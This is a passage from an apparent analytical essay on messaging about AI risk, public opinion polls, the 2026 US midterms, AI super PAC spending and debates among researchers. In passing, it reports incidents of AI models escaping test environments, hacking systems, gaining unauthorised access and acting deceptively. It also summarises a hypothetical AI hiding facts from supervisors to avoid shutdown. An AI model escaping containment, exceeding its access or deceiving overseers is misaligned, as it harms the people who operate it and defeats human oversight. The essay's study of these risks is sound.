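The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would still come out significant at the usual 5% level. The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the larger Study 3, the same measure rose slightly, so the fall was probably due to chance.

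The effects on existential concern are modest. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every hundred people moving up one point and the rest not changing. On a ten-point version of the scale in Study 3, the rise of 0.31 was not statistically significant after the correction. The control group read nothing, so demand effects may explain some of the increase. Still, the results count against Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction.

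People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. In a post announcing the paper, Hoes called the existential worries "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to that label but points out that her use of it makes the finding more credible, since any bias she had would have favoured the critics.

These results don't cover institutions, which have limited money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms. This could happen even if voters stayed just as worried about those harms, because a minister who attends a summit on extinction risk has less time for a hearing on biased hiring software.

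*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts institutions from AI's present harms. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, which then increased fears of extinction. Even if the talk did cause the hype, the hype might not distract anyone from present harms. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from those harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't test any of these steps. Records of research grants, regulators' staffing and legislative hearings would be better evidence, though researchers can't randomly assign governments to receive messages about extinction.

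### Messengers and tone

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether it matters who delivers a message. They randomly gave 2,142 Americans a positive text about AI's effect on the environment, a negative one or none, and attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist. People then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each text moved the average rating from the control group's.

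| | Scientist | Journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of the message made a large difference, while the messenger made almost none. The messenger affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, people's preference for AI-enabled fridges, and that effect could easily be due to chance.

A large change in belief had only a small effect on policy views. On another 200-point scale, the negative texts raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. If the texts had no effect, a rise at least that large would occur about 3% of the time, and a change at least that large in either direction about 5% of the time. The positive texts lowered support by 4.2 points, which is weaker evidence of an effect.

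Scientists and journalists may be too similar for this comparison to settle the matter. A warning from an executive who sells AI could seem either unusually honest or self-serving. The research firm Engagious tested such warnings in July 2026, in focus groups where participants used dials to show their reactions to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

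In August, Engagious replaced the executives in its script with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that the July groups had dismissed as conjecture seemed plausible to the August groups. Engagious didn't assign the scripts at random, and it also made other changes, such as admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood. The difference is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that many people disbelieve warnings of catastrophe because they lack an example.

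There seem to be no randomised tests of clergy or party leaders as messengers on AI risk. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a test of prominent people's quotations for and against AI, with the names removed to avoid bias. Showing the names to a random half of respondents would measure how much the names matter.

The best evidence on tone is an experiment with 1,200 Americans that compared fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about AI's existential risk. Fearful appeals raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in development. All the appeals raised support for regulation compared with a control group. Hopeful ones raised it the most, partly because they persuaded people that regulation could work, so a campaigner who wants regulation may do best to describe both the danger and a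 credible remedy.

Studies conflict on whether vivid messages work better. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a 2023 test and concludes that stories about individual people may raise concern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that, for messages about jobs and children, a plain statement of the risk worked better than emotional storytelling. The studies asked different questions, and a story could frighten people without seeming like a good reason to sign a petition.

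### China, party loyalty and the industry's replies

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China win the AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials came to believe that whichever country first built AI with general human-level abilities would dominate permanently. For someone who accepts this, a safety rule that delays AI development by six months could let China dominate permanently.

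GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment in which Americans saw different messages about an AI arms race between the United States and China. Most of the messages did little to change people's preferences, but one led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Ordinary polls conflict on whether people would rather regulate AI or keep the lead over China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that voters consistently chose regulation, whereas the Public First poll described earlier found more people choosing the lead.

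The China argument can also support some safety measures. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on exporting AI to adversaries, and 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national-security testing of the most capable models. If the poll had about as many Democrats as Republicans (339), the margin of error on the gap between the parties is about 10 points, and only the gap on export controls exceeds that. Some conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that American rules would not bind China, but most of them favoured a binding international agreement. A campaigner might persuade this audience more effectively by proposing a treaty than by denying that there is a race.

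Party cues could matter more than any of these arguments. A cue is a signal from a trusted politician that "people like us" support or oppose something. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of American state legislators, attributes early bipartisan support for AI policy partly to the absence of established cues. Such cues may now be forming. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of them. Many other things changed in those two years, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of politicians' statements. An experiment could isolate it by telling a random half of Republican participants that President Trump supports a testing law and telling the other half nothing about his position.

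Sweeping reassurance from the industry is met with distrust. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 26% of Americans trusted leaders in government and technology who said AI would not cause widespread job losses, while 67% distrusted them. Participants in Engagious' groups didn't believe a script that promised dramatic gains in health, food production and the economy. But Engagious was looking for a script that would win support for safety rules, and an AI company might write a more convincing script for its own side.

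Narrower claims seem to work better. Brodeur and colleagues' positive texts about how AI can save energy in buildings raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points on the 200-point scale. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two experiments that messages about scientists' agreement increased support for AI. People who think alarm about AI is misplaced therefore have effective messages, and would probably do better to describe one proven benefit than to promise abundance.

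### Whether to lead with extinction

The simplest reason to name extinction is that many advocates fear it. The danger a speaker names also affects which remedies listeners want. When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect Americans from AI job losses, 54% wanted it to create good jobs and 17% wanted direct income support. Neither policy would stop a company from building a system it can't control, so a campaign about jobs could fully succeed without reducing the risk of extinction.

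Trippenbach and colleagues argue that present harms can lead to broader laws. For example, a chatbot linked to a child's suicide is a reason to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They concede that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. Their reasoning suggests that campaigners worried about extinction should prefer messages about children to messages about jobs, even though jobs scored higher, because a dangerous product leads more naturally to product testing than unemployment does.

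In Engagious' first round, participants backed six policies, including government testing and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. Concern about extinction may matter more for drastic measures, such as stopping all development of more powerful AI. Protecting children from chatbots wouldn't easily justify that, because a law on chatbots would be enough.

The main arguments against leading with the risk of extinction are that people won't believe it, that it will make them give up, and that failed predictions will discredit the people who make them. The evidence for disbelief is good, since people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm. But disbelief can change, because five headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm.

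There is less evidence that fear makes people give up. In the experiment on tone, fearful appeals increased support for action and made people more likely to seek information and discuss the risks. The hopeful appeal increased support for regulation more, though, so some people may well have felt helpless after the fearful one. A single message also can't reproduce the effect of hearing for years that everyone is going to die.

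No survey experiment can yet show how a failed forecast affects advocates' credibility, because that takes years to find out. The risk to credibility is greatest for forecasts with dates. A campaigner who says that AI will probably kill everyone by 2030 will lose credibility in 2031 if she is wrong, and people may then ignore a better-supported warning. A forecast of a 5% chance this century is harder to refute, but it gives people less reason to act this year.

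Warnings about nearer harms carry the same danger, possibly sooner. Blue Rose tested more than a thousand political videos, and those that combined AI with economic populism raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One example included the claim that "AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. If most of those jobs still exist in 2031, viewers will have seen the prediction fail in their own workplaces.

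On this evidence, campaigners have less need to choose between nearer harms and extinction than the dispute suggests. Engagious recommends starting with present problems, then describing a real incident, explaining catastrophic risk and ending with specific laws. That sequence starts with the more familiar harms without hiding the larger fear. It still needs a randomised test against messages that mention only extinction or only nearer harms, one that measures how many people in each group take action a month later.

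### Choosing a message because it works

Suppose a campaigner who cares mainly about extinction asks a mother to sign a petition for safer chatbots. Everything he tells her about chatbots is true, but he doesn't mention extinction because a message test showed that it would put her off. If she found out, she might object that he had hidden his reason and used her fear for her child to get what he wanted.

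He could reply that people often support the same law for different reasons. A doctor and an accountant can both campaign for a tobacco tax, one to save lives and the other to raise revenue, and neither has to mention the other's reason. This is a good defence if the law would do what he told the mother it would, such as requiring companies to test chatbots for harm to children as well as for catastrophic risks. But if the part about children is a token addition to a bill about something else, he has misled her, even though he told no lies.

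The objection is stronger when a message works by exploiting a mistake. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They acknowledge that stories of suicide may make such deaths seem more common than they are, but consider the stories useful "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner could avoid much of this problem by saying how rare the cases are, though that would make the message somewhat less effective.

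Hiding the real reason also harms public debate. People who think fears of extinction are mistaken can't challenge an argument that nobody makes openly. They may oppose a child-safety bill without being able to say that its most expensive provisions rest on a premise they reject. Trippenbach and colleagues deserve credit for publishing their strategy, but the people who see the resulting advertisements are unlikely to read the paper.

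The same standard applies to the industry and its allies. A company that opposes a safety law because it would delay a product, but talks only about China, is also choosing a reason because it persuades people. Advocates who warn of extinction can also be dishonest. One who puts the chance at 5% but tells an audience that AI will kill them has chosen the more effective message over the one he believes.

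## Public opinion and politics after the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, people who build AI warned the public about it on a larger scale than any researcher could arrange in an experiment. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, posted his reasons on X on 8 September. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). If insiders' warnings change minds, polls from before and after that week should differ. Americans voted in midterm elections eight weeks later, so any change in opinion could soon affect how people acted.

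### From a resignation to a call for a slowdown

Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, soon publicly agreed with Coxon and gave the estimate mentioned earlier, a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

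Paul Christiano also warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that asked the leading companies to slow down together. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the plan. Each company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices and company laptops. The companies would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. Amodei also wanted agreements with authoritarian states. He thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological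 weapons, was the most feasible, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI was the least feasible.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also endorsed the essay, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

Asked on 11 September whether extinction worried him, President Trump said it didn't, and that his concern was what would happen if America failed to "win AI". Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for the warnings, and he soon began calling fears of extinction a hoax. Associated Press' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported on 16 September that the industry was divided. Sandra Wachter, an academic at the Oxford Internet Institute, dismissed Terminator scenarios as a large distraction from real issues.

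China was the main practical obstacle to a slowdown. Amodei acknowledged that its cooperation would be hard to get, and the White House did not want to lose America's lead. Even a president who believed Coxon might have refused a slowdown that bound only American companies. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage.

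### What the polls can show

Quinnipiac asked in March and again in late September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm went from 55% to 53%, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times, which Quinnipiac called "little changed". If both polls had about 1,400 respondents and a design effect of 1.5, the true change in the share expecting more harm was probably between a fall of 6.5 points and a rise of 2.5, so a large increase in pessimism is unlikely.

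But Coxon and Amodei weren't warning about daily life. A bookkeeper could read their posts, start to fear superintelligence, and still expect AI to save her time next week. Quinnipiac's question about human survival is closer to their warnings, but a single result of 73% can't show whether opinion changed.

The most quoted poll of that month came from *Politico*. The polling firm Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September and asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said this was "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

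SmarterArticles cites this poll as evidence that the September week "did move the numbers", after describing a Yahoo and YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The two polls' questions are too different to compare. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could fairly call that a moderate risk, but would hardly call the outcome likely. Belief would appear to rise from 53% to 63% if "moderate" counts as a yes, and to fall to 37% if it doesn't, so the comparison can't show whether Coxon had any effect.

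YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, and its title suggests a bigger shift than Quinnipiac found. However, concern was already rising before anyone resigned. Semafor reports that in a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. At that pace, the share would rise about 4 points every six months without any new warning, so a poll from September 2025 is a poor baseline for judging what happened in September 2026.

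Other events could also have changed people's minds. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Candidates in an election campaign were arguing about data centres. Coxon's posts led reporters to cover all of these subjects, so even a sudden jump in worry might have come as much from the incidents as from the warnings about them.

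Overall opinion could also have stayed flat because the warnings worried Democrats while Trump's dismissal reassured as many Republicans. Quinnipiac's figures are good evidence against a large overall shift on the question it asked, but weak evidence that the public ignored the warnings.

The best test would use a survey that happened to be running on 8 September. The public had no notice of Coxon's resignation, so people interviewed on 7 September and on 10 September would otherwise differ mainly by chance. A jump between those dates would be hard to attribute to the summer's incidents. Pollsters would have to interview the same people again in November to find out whether it lasted.

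About half of the respondents in the *Politico* poll said that AI leaders who warned of extinction genuinely believed their warnings, while 26% called them marketing. This is surprising, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may find it easier to believe executives who say something that could hurt their business. They may also think the leaders are sincere but still not trust them with the technology.

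### Protests and bills

Turnout at protests has been small. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched through London past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. One of the organisers, PauseAI, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI in Britain, said each of the group's protests is bigger than the last.

SmarterArticles uses the march to argue that belief in AI extinction rose in September while behaviour stayed the same, but the march took place six months before the warnings, and the polls were of Americans. The march does show that widespread worry had produced very little protest by February, though only later turnout figures could show whether that changed after September.

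Low turnout at marches also doesn't prove that people are lying to pollsters. A person who thinks AI may kill everyone can reasonably doubt that one more marcher would prevent it. Few campaign groups have offered people anything to do besides march, and many people have never heard of these groups.

Some politicians acted, but they had started before Coxon did. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September that they would propose a ban on superintelligence and a pause in frontier development, with penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. They unveiled the bill on 23 September. Sanders cited the insiders' fears in support of it, so the warnings may have helped him get attention, but they can't have been the reason for the bill.

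### How much AI mattered to voters

Before September, even people who expected AI to cause human extinction rarely treated it as a leading issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2% who did both (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

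About 7% of the voters who expected extinction (2 out of 27) put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these figures rough, but they suggest that expecting extinction has almost no connection with how highly voters rank AI as an issue. A campaigner could persuade millions more people that extinction is likely and gain very few who vote on it. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

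The midterms on 3 November fitted this pattern. In an AP-NORC survey shortly before the vote, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI among voters' concerns (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Economic issues also came first in NBC's exit polls (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026). When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last of all the options, with 1%. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, gave that figure at a panel discussion (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

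AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in CBS exit polls, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This is compatible with the finding above because voters can call any number of issues a major factor but can name only one main reason for their vote.

Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election. Voters placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, two unpopular industries. Most voters are therefore unlikely to punish politicians for wanting to regulate AI, but they are also unlikely to punish them for doing nothing.

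### Data centres

In the election, voters acted on AI most clearly by opposing data centres. They decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other projects.

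These places are not a random sample of America. A town votes on a data centre when somebody has proposed one or its residents fear that somebody will, and campaigners have little reason to start a ballot measure they expect to lose. But national polls also show opposition. In a poll that EconoTimes cites, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and CBS found large majorities against one nationally and in every Senate battleground.

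The reasons people gave concerned electricity bills, water and the local environment, and had little to do with AI escaping control. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the previous year. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Buchanan recalled that when people heard that data centres power GPS and Netflix, they replied that both already seemed to work fine.

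Wider fears about AI probably played some part, since people who hold them can vote against a nearby data centre. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the same discussion that general anxiety about AI influenced how people saw data centres, and that executives' public warnings had reinforced that anxiety. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain less about any specific thing AI had done than about a world "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control.

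A vote against a data centre is weak evidence of support for AI safety. A company could pay for its own power plant, recycle its water and build in a county that wants the tax revenue. That would address most of the neighbours' complaints without changing the model it trains. Local bans could slow AI if enough places adopted them, whatever the voters' motives. But Mamo, who opposed a national ban, pointed out that some parts of the country want the development.

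Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, presents the election as a revolt against data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. However, voters in NBC's exit polls preferred Democrats on almost every issue, so these candidates might have won without mentioning data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, a Democrat in Pennsylvania, both grew more sceptical of data centres as election day approached, but only Shapiro won.

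In CBS's exit polls, most self-identified Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. This suggests that, for them at least, party mattered more than the issue.

### What the money bought

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily to influence AI policy. (A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and is separate from the polling firm of the same name. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is a significant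 backer of Public First. Amodei gave it $1 million himself. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle. More than a quarter of that went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's main AI safety law, the RAISE Act. In the Democratic primary for a seat in New York City, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. He came second to Micah Lasher in June.

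Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters had to choose between him and Bores on other grounds, and the result does not show that they rejected AI safety. Outspending the industry by nearly two to one was not enough to secure a seat. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If he is right, the industry may have helped to publicise the laws it opposed.

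After the primaries, the networks largely avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Another possible reason is that donors who want allies in Congress get more for their money by backing candidates who are certain to win. But the networks had spent freely on uncertain primaries, which fits the observers' explanation better.

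The industry spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the election results as a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

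That goes too far. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, including most of those backed by the side that wants stronger safeguards, so the national swing to the Democrats is a simpler explanation than anger about AI. To isolate the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare these races with similar ones in which neither network spent anything. A more modest conclusion is that spending tens of millions of dollars did not make light regulation a winning cause. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

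### Is AI safety becoming a partisan issue?

By September 2026, liberals were more likely than conservatives to worry about AI causing human extinction, though the two groups had been about equally concerned in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals over that period, while it barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

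Other polls from September 2026 also put Democrats ahead on concern, by amounts that depend on the question:

| Question | Democratic side | Republican side | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
| Pause AI development | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% of Democrats | 54% of Republicans | 22 |
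| AI risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

If the *Politico* poll included about 700 voters for each candidate, the margin of error on the first two gaps would be about 5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain either. But Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain.

Trump's voters had not adopted his view either. Days after he said he had no concerns about extinction, three in five of them saw at least a moderate risk, and slightly more wanted to pause development (44%) than to continue it (40%). The poll was taken too early to show whether his supporters would come to agree with him after months of hearing a president call the fear a hoax, or would keep disagreeing, as many of them seem to do about data centres.

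The parties' voters remained closer together on regulation than their politicians were. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Persily saw little difference between the parties in the areas that voted to restrict data centres. Each of the two super PAC networks has one arm for each party, so both camps have a reason to keep some Republicans and some Democrats on their side.

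Opinion on AI safety is therefore partly partisan. Democrats are more worried and more willing to stop development, but Republican voters have not rejected safety rules the way their president has rejected the warnings. The gap may be widening more because of who is in power than because of AI. The parties' confidence in government regulation seems to shift for the same reason. If that is why liberals became more afraid, the gap should shrink or reverse under the next Democratic president. If it doesn't, the parties' positions on AI are a more likely cause, and the division will probably be harder to undo.

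## Ways to change researchers' attitudes

In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) asks how to get AI researchers to choose designs that are safe and good for society. What he calls extrinsic measures act on researchers from outside, as when a government forbids a design or a funder pays only for projects that include safety tests. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to build safe systems, for example through a norm in their field or a message from someone they respect.

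Baum thinks intrinsic measures matter at least as much as extrinsic ones, partly because people's reactions to a rule can determine whether it works. Laws requiring owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed with very little enforcement. A rule that people resent needs policing and may backfire. Baum's example is a constitutional ban on burning the American flag, which some people believe would increase flag burning by making it a protest against the government. Similarly, requiring every author at a conference to write about the dangers of AI might lead them to see safety as paperwork.

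Neither example is about AI, and the United States has never adopted the flag amendment, so the backlash is a prediction. Baum used examples from other subjects because little research existed on AI researchers. There is now some evidence on what changes their minds, though more of it is about arguments than rules.

### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

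Gates asked researchers what they thought of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. For example, an AI chief executive might be told to maximise profit without exploiting people. Engineers struggle to express "without exploiting people" mathematically, so the system may pursue something slightly different. The second was the self-preservation argument described earlier. If the AI chief executive could be shut down when people dislike its plans, it might leave awkward facts out of its memo to its supervisors.

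Fifty-five researchers accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation and 40 never did. For the second argument, 55 did and 36 did not. Objectors commonly said that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, that companies would test systems before releasing them, that nobody would give an AI such a goal, or that humans would supervise it. Most of these objections are predictions that somebody will prevent an AI system from going wrong, not denials that it could. Those predictions are partly about companies and governments, on which AI researchers have no special expertise.

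Of the 58 people who discussed whether the interview had changed their mind about anything, 24 (41%) said it had. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 interviewees had, the share would be 25%.

Gates emailed 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work. The follow-up was longer than in most of the experiments on the public described earlier, and it covered actions as well as beliefs. But there was no control group, and the researchers were replying to the person who had interviewed them. Gates also didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved. Of those who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest.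 Some of the rest may have accepted the argument later, while others may have found better reasons to reject it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Gates also found that AI researchers prefer technical material by other AI researchers to philosophical material. This fits Baum's advice to use respected messengers. However, it is only evidence of what researchers will read, and the tests of campaign messages suggest that the material people like best may not be what changes their minds.

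### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested twice whether people come to agree if they argue for longer than a single conversation. In its 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity and had incentives to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and neither group changed the other's forecasts much. Critics replied that the participants had too little time for the subject, and that many had never heard the case for AI risk from someone who could make it well.

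The institute designed its next exercise around those complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the exercise, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other well-informed people, and the search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Participants read background material, debated on a forum, and every two weeks had a video call with a member of the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

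| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
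| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The worried group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. Argument caused little of this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. Their median rose, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

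Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain it either. The organisers and participants suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

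The effect is so small partly because a crux can change a sceptic's estimate a lot in relative terms and still leave it far from the other side's. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear by 2030. If it appears, she will raise her estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41%. The warning sign would more than triple her estimate but still leave it more than 20 points below that of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%.

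The groups disagreed mainly about the speed of change and what counts as evidence. Both expected very capable AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were close. But the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

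These 22 people were chosen because they disagreed, so typical researchers may be easier to persuade. Scientists in other fields can be stubborn too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had worked on joint studies with their opponents reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

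A campaigner for safety rules might not need people to agree on the size of the risk. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The campaigner could ask these sceptics which rules they already support, instead of spending eight weeks trying and failing to raise their estimates from 1% to 20%.

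### A norm that already existed

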